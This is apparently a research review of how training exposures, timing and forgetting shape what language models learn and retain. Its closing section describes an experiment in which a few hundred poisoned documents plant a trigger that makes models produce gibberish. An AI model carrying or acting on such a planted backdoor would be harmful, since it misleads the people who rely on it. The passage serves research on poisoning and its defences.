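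The model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. When it read one, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people in the test half. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes. Changing the wording of the biographies, with the same model and training settings, made an enormous difference:

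| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different sentences in different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. When each person had one fixed biography, the classifier was correct about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding text, including the person's birth date and university, and a question supplies only the name. When each person had five varied and shuffled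 biographies, the classifier was correct almost every time as soon as the model had read the name. This explanation also fits the model's 33% accuracy on questions about birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the fixed biographies.

The same mechanism would explain a result from Hubble, where 16 exact copies of a biography were enough for near-perfect answers when the prompt included all the preceding text, but not when it included only the name. Wei and colleagues also trained versions of their models on biographies reworded by GPT-4.1 mini. At high insertion counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings did better than the one trained on exact copies when the prompt gave only the name. Varied wording therefore helps a fairly large model trained on 100 billion tokens, mostly web text, as well as tiny models trained only on biographies.

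Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and university subjects, but the model still failed to answer the originals. They suspect that a handful of test examples is too few for the model to generalize from. A fact such as a birthday is also easier to restate than the reasoning behind an exam answer.

Varied wording matters in fine-tuning as well. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as the existence of a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They either repeated a plain statement of the fact in two formats or used 24 varied examples. They graded each answer by two standards. The lenient standard accepted any answer that contained the fact, while the strict one required the correct conclusion. A model might meet the lenient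 standard by stating that the metal melts in the cold, but fail the strict one because it doesn't conclude that a container made of the metal can't hold liquid nitrogen.

After training on the repeated statement, the lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points above the strict ones, compared with 3 to 4 points after training on the varied examples. Training longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact. Training on 24 prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact cut the gap almost as much as the varied examples did, from 27.4 points to 5.4. The smaller gap is therefore probably not just a result of some varied examples giving away the conclusions by describing consequences of the fact.

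A model can learn to retrieve a fact that appears in only one wording if the training data includes questions about similar facts or rewords them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, though each person had only one biography. Giving some people ("celebrities") varied biographies also improved the answers about people with a single biography. This resembles the canary result in the previous section, where frequent examples made rare ones easier to learn.

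### How many facts fit, and after how many exposures

The 2024 paper by Allen-Zhu and Li asks how much a model can store in total. They measure this in bits. Each invented person has one of 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, and the city of work follows from the employer. That makes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so specifying one takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) = 47.6 bits. The names carry some information too. A model that still has some uncertainty about a fact has stored fewer bits of it, and its loss measures that uncertainty. The result is

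bits per parameter = *N* · [log₂ *N*₀ + log₂ *S*₀ − (name loss + fact loss) / ln 2] / *P*

where *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names (160 million), *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of facts, and *P* the number of parameters. The losses are sums over the tokens of the name or the facts, so the filler in between doesn't count.

For models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the highest value was slightly above 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and slightly above 1 bit after 100. By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters could hold all six facts about roughly 3.8 million people after 1,000 exposures, or 1.9 million after 100. Increasing the exposures per fact tenfold therefore only doubles the number of facts the model can hold. If training includes 190 million biography exposures in total, the model could learn the facts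 about 1.9 million people at 100 exposures each, but only 190,000 people at 1,000 each.

A model reaches these maximums when it has more facts to learn than it can store. After 1,000 exposures, models whose data needed at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends partly on how many other facts the model must store in the same parameters. It also depends on the network's design. After 1,000 exposures, all the designs that Allen-Zhu and Li tried stored about the same amount, but after 100, GPT-2's design stored about 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs. The researchers traced the difference to a component that takes longer to train. A design can therefore be worse at learning rare facts without having a lower capacity.

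A high bit count doesn't guarantee that a model can retrieve what it stored. Models that read the same biography 1,000 times also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, only slightly less than models that read 1,000 different versions. But in the earlier experiment, models that saw a single wording could use almost none of what they stored to answer questions.

### The curve from exposures to accuracy

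To measure how likely a model is to know a fact it has seen 50 times, which bits per parameter don't show, researchers have to insert different facts at different rates and test each one. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They wrote 2,048 facts about invented things, such as a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. They used a language model to turn each fact into 200 to 300 short texts, averaging about 20 tokens each, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They scattered these texts through the pretraining data of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models on the facts with four-choice questions that never appeared in training.

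Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. In English it started at 34% for facts the model had never seen, climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures, and levelled off near 1,000 at 96%. On an exactly logarithmic curve between those two endpoints, the first 31 exposures would produce half of the gain. Each fact had at most 300 texts, so for a fact with 1,000 exposures the model saw each text about three to five times.

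The starting point matters when reading such curves. Gaber and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented facts about people who had common first and last names. Accuracy was already 60% without any exposure and levelled off at about 87%. They suspect the cause was text about real people with the same names, or poorer questions. A researcher who tested only at 1,000 exposures and ignored the starting point would greatly overestimate how much the model learned from those exposures.

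The main purpose of the study was to find out whether an exposure in one language counts in another. Each group of facts appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English and, independently, 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in Arabic. The researchers then fitted

accuracy in English = α + β₁ · (English exposures) + β₂ · (Arabic exposures)

and the corresponding equation for Arabic. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for the 360-million-parameter model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Taken literally, a thousand exposures in the other language were worth about 9 native ones in the small model and 59 in the large one. Because the equation is linear and the true curve is not, these are rough values.

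Differences in grammar and culture are not needed to explain why a foreign exposure has so little value. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on English and a copy of English in which every token had a different number, and exposures in one copy had no value in the other. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent but kept the Arabic word order, the value of a foreign exposure in the small model rose from 0.9% to 12.6%.

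Adding French translations of the invented biographies, by contrast, raised the share of correct answers to about 40%. French and English biographies share many tokens, because they spell the person's name, and probably much else, the same way. In the Arabic experiment, the names were in a different script and shared no tokens with the English ones. Counting exposures to a fact "in whatever wording" is therefore reasonable within one language and perhaps between closely related ones, but not between English and Arabic.

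### Why counts of mentions suggest slower learning

Finding every sentence that states a given fact in a natural corpus is very hard, so researchers have estimated exposure by counting mentions of the entity the fact is about. Kandpal and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that models learn facts much more slowly than in the experiments with invented facts. Gaber and colleagues suggest that this method may overcount exposures, because many texts mention an entity without stating the fact.

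If one mention in ten stated the fact, 1,000 mentions would be 100 exposures, and overcounting would move the whole curve to the right by a factor of ten without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. If the proportion also varied between entities, averaging over them would flatten the curve. For example, a politician's name might appear a million times with hardly any reference to a birthplace, while half of the texts about a village might mention its region.

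This explanation is plausible, but Gaber and colleagues didn't test it on a natural corpus, and their setup makes learning look easy. Each text is about 20 tokens long and written to convey one fact, and the model only has to pick one of four answers, which is easier than producing the answer unaided.

Mentions that omit a fact can still affect a model's answers. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* asked small models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked whichever name appeared more often in the training data. This shortcut disappeared when the researchers made all names equally frequent. The 16 documents that mention Anya Forger but not her birthday might therefore make a model more likely to answer with her name, which a careless test could mistake for knowledge.

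A better estimate for natural text is co-occurrence, the number of times the subject and the answer appear in the same stretch of text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counts co-occurrences for 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. The counts for OLMo come from its actual training sequences, about 2 trillion tokens. Co-occurrence counts are also too high, because "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" can appear together in a passage about somebody else's trumpet, but they are closer than a count of every mention of Miles Davis.

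Instead of testing answers, they examined how the models represent the facts internally. For each kind of fact, they looked for a single linear map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that turns the model's representation of a musician into its representation of the instrument. They checked the map by using it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would name the guitar, and recorded how often such edits worked. The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count. Above a certain average count, edits worked more than 90% of the time:

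| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The simple representations also tended to appear for the kinds of fact that the models recalled well, and the average count predicted these representations at every stage of training the researchers examined. But the researchers didn't assign the frequencies at random, so common facts may be easier to learn for other reasons, such as clearer or more varied texts about them. The thresholds also apply to the average over a kind of fact, so they don't mean that a model needs 1,998 sentences to learn one musician's instrument.

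### Measuring a training method in exposures

Researchers can compare training methods by plotting recall against exposures for each one. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) does this for low-precision training, which saves computation by rounding numbers more coarsely. Developers commonly use a 16-bit format called BF16 and have begun to try 4-bit formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4. They usually judge a format by the average loss on text the model hasn't seen.

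Lu and Zhang trained a network of about 40 million parameters on invented biographies, with equal numbers of people appearing 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. They did this with 16-bit and with simulated 4-bit arithmetic, and measured the horizontal distance between the two recall curves. At each level of recall from 20% to 80%, they took the base-2 logarithm of the exposures that each method needed and subtracted one from the other. If the average difference is Δ, then

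exposure multiplier = 2^Δ

Models trained in 4-bit needed 1.32 times as many exposures per fact as models trained in 16-bit when the training data was only biographies, and 1.52 times as many when biographies made up 7% of a corpus of web text. A fact that takes 20 exposures to learn in 16-bit training would take about 30 in 4-bit training on the web-text corpus. The average loss differed by only 0.5% and 2%, respectively.

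The average loss hides the gap because it weights each fact by its frequency. The nine groups of people are equal in size, so the group with 256 exposures accounts for half of the fact tokens (256 of 511 parts), and both models have learned those facts. In the runs with biographies alone, 4-bit training raised the loss on the fact tokens by 0.67 to 0.85 for people seen one to four times, but by at most 0.07 for people seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 when every fact counted equally and 0.04 when facts were weighted by frequency, and including the sentences around the facts dilutes it further. In the runs with web text, the loss was even less informative about these facts because it was measured on text with none of the biographies.

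Comparing the curves horizontally also reduces the problem from the previous section, that the number of copies needed depends on the test. A stricter measure of recall would lower both curves, but if it is a fixed, increasing function of the old measure, the horizontal distance between the curves stays the same, and so does the multiplier. Lu and Zhang found that requiring the full answer instead of its first token changed their main multipliers by at most 0.07.

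Part of the difference arises during the test, because the 4-bit model also rounds its numbers when it answers. When both models were tested with 16-bit arithmetic, the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30. The rest of the difference comes from training. The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, scales each change according to the recent size of the gradients. Rounding errors make the gradients look larger, so each exposure moves the parameters a little less in the right direction, and random movement makes up more of each step. Rounding only in the gradient computation raised the average loss by 0.1%, which most developers would ignore, but the model still needed 1.13 times as many exposures.

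A remedy can also help less with rare facts than with the loss. In the runs with biographies alone, an adaptation of Nvidia's published recipe for 4-bit training removed 60% of the loss gap but only 42% of the extra exposures, measured on a logarithmic scale. In web text, it removed about an eighth of them, with a very wide margin of error.

Lu and Zhang's absolute numbers differ from those for the invented spices and companies. In web text, their models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. By contrast, Gaber and colleagues found steep gains up to 300 exposures. Lu and Zhang used only five sentence templates per fact and prompted the model with the beginning of one, so their test is closer to completing a familiar sentence than to answering a new question. Their biographies were also a far larger share of the text,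 which can affect the results by itself.

### Larger models need fewer exposures

In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, OLMo-7B needed fewer than half as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B. Wei and colleagues also found that the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model showed measurable memorization at fewer insertions than the 1-billion-parameter one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from their factual knowledge, cites another experiment in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts considerably more effectively than models with 1 billion.

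It is much less clear how quickly the number falls. GPT-J is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B but needed only about half as many co-occurrences, so differences in training and corpus can matter as much as a sevenfold difference in size. A threshold measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even one of about the same size.

Large models may have an advantage partly because of their greater capacity, but they should have room to spare for commonly stated facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If a model of that size doesn't know something from an obscure Wikipedia article, the cause is more likely too few exposures than a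 lack of space. Models do run out of space for larger collections of rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorizing everything in Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

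## Timing, forgetting and retention

A count of exposures ignores when in training each one occurred. Two models can train on the same fact equally often and still differ greatly in how well they recall it at the end, because one trained on it in the last days and the other months earlier. The count predicts what a model retains only if every exposure has the same lasting effect, and experiments that follow single exposures through training show that these effects differ a lot.

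### How the effect of an exposure fades

Chang and colleagues resumed training OLMo from three checkpoints, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and mixed their invented passages into the normal data. Forty passages appeared ten times each in identical form, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared ten times each in different wordings, and forty more appeared only once. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, others paraphrased it, and others could be completed only by combining several of its sentences.

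After each exposure, the log probability of the tested phrase jumped within a few training steps and then fell. It usually stayed somewhat above its old level until the next exposure, so the gains added up. The jump was larger in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion. The jump was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, so a model trained on far more text doesn't learn more from one exposure to a new fact.

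The decline follows a simple rule. Retention, the fraction of the gain that is left, falls along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure:

retention after *t*₂ steps = retention after *t*₁ steps − *a* · log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁)

For the larger model at 500 billion tokens, with identical repeats, *a* was 0.25. A quarter of the original gain is lost between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting slows over time. The formula is logarithmic, although Chang and colleagues call it a power law. Predicted retention therefore reaches zero after a finite number of steps, whereas under a power law it would approach zero but never reach it.

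Identical repeats raised the probabilities more than rewordings did, but the gain also faded faster. In the same model, *a* was 0.25 for repeats and 0.21 for rewordings when the test sentence came from the passage, and 0.20 and 0.15 when it required combining sentences. A thousand steps after the last exposure, both groups were at about the same level. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models improve when developers remove duplicates from a corpus. In the smaller model at the same stage of training, however, the gain from rewordings faded slightly faster.

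Batch size also matters. When the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each passage made up a larger part of its batch and raised the probabilities more. But the gain faded faster, with *a* rising from 0.25 to 0.31 for identical repeats.

### The longest useful gap between exposures

If retention reaches zero, there is a longest useful gap between exposures. When a fact appears less often than that, the model loses the whole gain from each exposure before the next and never learns the fact, however long training goes on. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. They estimate it at about 105 billion tokens for identical repeats in the larger model at 500 billion tokens. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, a fact would then have to appear at least 140 times, evenly spaced, for the gains to accumulate.

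With the small batches, the threshold was only 2.8 billion tokens, and the same run would need more than 5,000 exposures. Most of this drop follows directly from the batch size, because batches 16 times smaller take 16 times as many steps to cover the same text. The threshold in steps fell by a factor of only about 2.3, from 25,000 to 11,000.

A maximum gap between exposures sets a minimum frequency. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a hundred evenly spaced exposures would be plenty in a run of 1 trillion tokens but useless in a run of 15 trillion. However, Chang and colleagues followed the decline for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated the line to a point more than 16 times as far away. If forgetting slows more than the line implies, the threshold could be much longer or might not exist. They also warn that the true threshold probably varies with the kind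 of fact.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that rarity leads to forgetting. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five small models and tracked how well they predicted a million tokens in texts that weren't in the training data. Predictions of rare tokens were more likely to get worse after improving. But rare tokens differ from common ones in many other ways, and predicting a word in a new text isn't the same as remembering a fact.

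### Texts from the first and last quarters of training

Hubble tests the effect of timing directly. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without inserted texts. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They placed each text whole between two ordinary documents, with at most one inserted text per sequence. To keep the counts exact, they removed 7,540 training documents that matched an inserted text.

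Wei and colleagues spread the copies over the entire training run for the core models, which memorized them less when the run was longer. To test timing, they trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, show that it had learned them and then forgotten them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of them than when they were evenly spread.

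The model forgot the early texts even though their copies were close together. A text with 256 copies appears about every 400 million tokens when spread over the whole run, and about every 100 million when confined to a quarter of it. Both gaps are far below any threshold Chang and colleagues estimated. Short gaps let memorization build up but don't prevent forgetting once the exposures stop, and 75 billion tokens of other text followed the first quarter.

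Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training for this reason. Whether the advice holds may depend on how early the data appears. The first quarter of Hubble's training ends after 25 billion tokens, when a model is still changing rapidly. Even at 170 billion tokens, Chang and colleagues' smaller model learned so erratically that the decay formula fitted hardly any of its results.

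### One exposure in an official training run

Both experiments used texts or models made for research. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one exposure to a real document in a developer's own training run. They studied OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model was trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage called mid-training, during which the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

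The institute has published the model from before and after mid-training, along with the exact order of the data. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat mid-training with the same data in the same order, replacing only 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with their own documents. The institute's original run serves as the counterfactual run.

They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The two documents in a pair had the same kind of source, a similar length, and a similar difficulty for the model before mid-training. A coin flip decided which one to insert. For each document, they then computed

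gain = average log probability per token in the new model − the same average in the institute's model

and subtracted the gain of the held-out document from that of the inserted one. The subtraction matters because the new model could have improved on both documents for reasons unrelated to either.

The main result comes from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared just once and a search of the pretraining and mid-training data had found no overlap of 40 words or more. One exposure raised the log probability by 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), making each token about 2.2% more probable. For a document of 1,000 tokens, this multiplies the probability of the whole text by about four billion, but the text is still far too improbable for the model to write out. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

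The effect also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Even with the counterfactual model, which no outsider would have, someone could rarely tell from the gain whether a particular document was in the training data. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the basic test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a version that adjusts for noise in each document caught 8.8%. Detecting that a whole collection was in the data is much easier, and 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of doing so.

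Two sources can have similar average gains but very different detection rates. The average gain was 0.0251 for StackExchange posts and 0.0232 for arXiv papers. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test detected 52% of the posts but only 5.5% of the papers, because gains varied more among the papers.

Some arXiv papers appeared more than once:

| Copies | Rise in log probability per token | Rise per copy |
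|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 |

The 32nd copy added about as much as the first. In a fitted curve, the effect grows as *r* to the power of 1.00 ± 0.04. This need not contradict the standard duplication curve, on which the fraction of extractable texts grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. Extraction is an all-or-nothing test, so the fraction of texts that pass it needn't grow at the same rate as the log probability.

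The spacing of the copies made little difference. The effect was 0.0757 for sixty papers whose four copies all fell within 1% of the run, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread over the whole stage. Other exposures to the same text also did little to reduce the effect. Wikipedia pages already in both the pretraining and mid-training data gained 0.0164 from one additional exposure, almost as much as the 0.0182 for new pages.

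### Learning rate as a weight on exposure

Documents seen early in mid-training had almost the same effect on the final model as documents seen near the end. The effect rose by only 0.0004 for every 1,000 updates (gradient steps) that a document came later. Taken at face value, this means the model forgot nothing over some 45 billion tokens. Chang, Tu and Bergen cite a similar finding from 2023, that whether a model memorizes a text does not depend on when in training it sees the text.

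The checkpoints show that the model in fact forgot a lot. Banaei and colleagues measured the effect at 24 points in the run, one every 1,000 updates:

| | Inserted before update 4,000 | Inserted after update 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effect per token | 0.0843 | 0.0217 |
| Part of the peak left at the end | 21% | 82% |
| Effect left at the end | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The early documents had a much larger effect at first because the learning rate was high, but most of that effect was lost over the many updates that followed. The late documents had a smaller effect and less time to lose it, so the effect that remained at the end was almost the same for both. These differences can't be seen from the final checkpoint alone, because the documents that had less time to be forgotten were also learned at a lower learning rate. Even the 21% retention figure is too high, because the first checkpoint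 after an insertion came about 500 updates later on average and missed the true peak.

A count could allow for this by giving each exposure a weight:

final trace ≈ sum over exposures of (initial effect at the current learning rate × retention until the end of training)

An ordinary count gives every exposure the same weight. That was nearly right for this run, but only because the learning rate fell at a pace that happened to offset the forgetting. With a constant learning rate, late exposures would count for more. If the rate dropped sharply near the end, they could count for less, as Schwarzschild and colleagues saw when they moved canaries to the end of a run with a shrinking learning rate.

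The initial effect isn't proportional to the learning rate either. The model trained on the late documents at an average learning rate less than a tenth of that for the early ones, but their peak effect was about a quarter as large. This may be partly because a high learning rate also speeds up forgetting before the first measurement.

The OLMo 2 checkpoints also allow a rough test of the logarithmic decay formula over much longer delays than Chang and colleagues observed. The middle columns below use the threshold Chang and colleagues estimated for identical repeats in the 1-billion-parameter model at 1.5 trillion tokens, the closest match in size and amount of training. Both predictions start from the value at 500 updates after an exposure, roughly when Banaei and colleagues measured their peak.

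| Updates since the exposure | Predicted, counting tokens | Predicted, counting steps | Measured in OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 73% | 67% | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 43% | 31% | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 18% | 1% | 19% |

The two predictions differ because a step in OLMo 2 processes half as many tokens. The prediction based on tokens fits well at every delay, while the one based on steps fails at the longest delays. This isn't strong evidence for counting tokens, because the falling learning rate would slow late forgetting, and the batch-size experiment pointed towards counting steps. The curve seems to keep its shape in a second model, out to about 30 billion tokens. None of these delays is long enough to show whether retention ever reaches zero.

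The learning rate may also be one reason why Hubble forgot early texts but OLMo 2 did not. The runs differed in other ways too. OLMo 2 had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before the inserted documents appeared, and it trained on at most 50 billion more afterwards. A sensitive document that appears early in mid-training therefore cannot be assumed to be forgotten by the end, even if the Hubble runs suggest that one at the start of pretraining may be.

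### Gains without exposure

The new model also assigned higher probability to the held-out documents, which neither model had trained on. The gain was 0.0066 nats per token for StackExchange posts, 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0421 for arXiv papers. The gain for arXiv papers is almost twice the 0.0232 that came from inserting a paper itself.

The shift probably occurred because about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and training on some papers makes a model better at predicting others. The two runs also differed in some technical settings, which could account for part of the shift. But two of the institute's runs with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 on average on such documents, and the largest shift was in the source with the most inserted text.

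Nearly two thirds of an inserted paper's total gain thus came from other documents. The run contained about 7,000 insertions of arXiv papers, so each one raised the log probability of an unrelated paper by about 0.000006 on average, roughly a four-thousandth of the effect of a paper's own insertion. Counting copies of a text captures the strongest exposures but misses many weak ones whose combined effect can be larger.

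Anyone who measures exposure without matched documents risks mistaking a difference between the documents for exposure. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data. A test for whether a collection was in the training data wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers doesn't help, because they all differ from the posts in the same way.

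### What later training leaves behind

Developers follow mid-training with post-training, which turns a model into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full post-training procedure to both models, using the same data in the same order. The procedure consists of fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The average effect of one exposure fell to 70% of its pre-procedure size after fine-tuning, rose to 90% after training on pairs, and ended at 89% after reinforcement learning.

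The effect changed a good deal in individual documents, which the average does not show. Its strength in a pair before post-training correlated only 0.32 with its strength afterwards. Detection also became harder, most of all for StackExchange posts, whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.75 (0.5 is chance).

The recovery from 70% to 90% is odd, since the model hadn't seen the documents again in between. It may partly reflect a change in scale, because the spread of the effects shrank and grew with their average. Relative to that spread, the effect declined at every step. Still, a drop in a measured effect doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

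### Forgotten or only hidden

O'Neill and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge by teaching a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another, then asking it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training data for each fact was one repeated statement, and 46% when it was 24 varied examples.

The obvious explanation is that a fact lasts longer if the model learned it from varied examples. A second experiment tested this by varying the data for an early fact separately from the data for the ten facts that followed:

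| Early fact taught by | Ten later facts taught by | Questions about the early fact answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
| Repeated statement | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

How well the model retained the early fact depended almost entirely on the later training, and how it had learned the fact made no clear difference. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models forgot repeated text faster than reworded text, even though the same web text followed both. Their later text was a broad mixture, while O'Neill and colleagues trained on one narrow fact at a time, which probably causes far more forgetting. Training on a repeated sentence also changed the model's parameters more than training on varied examples did, so the size of the change may matter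 more than the variety of the examples.

The model kept clear traces of some facts that it could no longer give in its answers. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned from a repeated statement, but the statement's log probability kept a median of 69% of its original gain. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with the older ones without erasing them. O'Neill and colleagues point out that they didn't show the lost answers could be recovered, and a raised probability for one sentence is weaker evidence than a correct answer.

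Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, where they observed lost recall return. They trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it knew them all. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those in B but not with those in A. Recall of A collapsed almost at once. Much of it returned as training on the new people continued, although the model never saw A again. Recall of A then declined slowly and did not recover.

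A simplified model explains the three phases. The internal representations of all the people have something in common. At the start of fine-tuning, every new answer lies in the same region of the vocabulary, so the updates all push in one direction, and the common part carries this push over to the old people as well. If α is the strength of the common part, then

speed at which an old representation moves = −α × average error on the new facts

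All the old representations shift together towards the new answers. Those answers now outrank the facts in A, but the differences between the old representations, which encode who has which attribute, remain largely intact.

Recovery depends on normalization, a standard component that keeps the representations at a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for what is specific to each person. At first this helps with the new people, because the model's specific predictions about them are wrong. Once the model has learned the correct ones, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it, which brings the old facts back. Small changes to individual facts also accumulate throughout and cause the slow final decline.

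Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the common shift, and the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts. But when the new answers overlapped with both A and B, recall of both declined slowly and steadily and did not recover. Hidden knowledge therefore explains only some forgetting, and how much depends on the later data. A privacy auditor shouldn't assume that a phone number is gone just because the model has stopped producing it.

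### Early exposure and later learning

Early exposure seemed to do almost nothing for retention in the Hubble runs, but Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* that it can help if the model is trained on the same data again later. They trained models in three stages: pretraining on web text, post-training on a specialized collection such as writing about music, and fine-tuning on something unrelated, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part or all of the music data into pretraining.

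Immediately after post-training, the models with and without early exposure predicted new music text about equally well, so a test at that point would not have shown the benefit of early exposure. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had lost less of this ability, and the benefit grew with the amount of music data in pretraining. The benefit appeared in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and also when the specialized data was instructions instead of music.

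These models had also seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model saw each music document exactly once. They varied only how many of the documents came in pretraining and how many in post-training. Saving them all for post-training gave the best predictions right after that stage, but splitting them between the two stages did so after the chemistry training. The better schedule therefore depended on whether one measured learning or retention.

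Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple linear network. If pretraining includes some music, the network develops features that only music uses. Post-training can then build on these features, and later training on chemistry doesn't change them because chemistry doesn't activate them. Without early exposure, the features never form, so post-training has to alter features that music shares with other subjects, and the chemistry training then overwrites those changes. In this theory, a small amount of early data can be enough, provided it raises the specialized features above the level at which the network starts to learn them.

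The two results are compatible because Hubble never repeated its early texts and tested models on those particular texts, while Feng and colleagues measured how well a model predicts new text on a whole subject, which is closer to a skill than to a memory. Feng and colleagues also used the specialized data at most once in pretraining and tested only ordinary fine-tuning as the final stage, so it is unknown whether the protection survives reinforcement learning.

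## Number of documents

The number of documents predicts surprisingly well whether a model learns one kind of behavior, even though exposures can differ greatly in how long their effects last. Souly and colleagues taught models to respond in an unusual way to a particular phrase, called a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. They claim that this takes nearly the same number of documents however much other text the model trains on.

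### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and repeated each setup with three random seeds, training 72 models in all.

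The behavior was producing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when a text looks random. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success.

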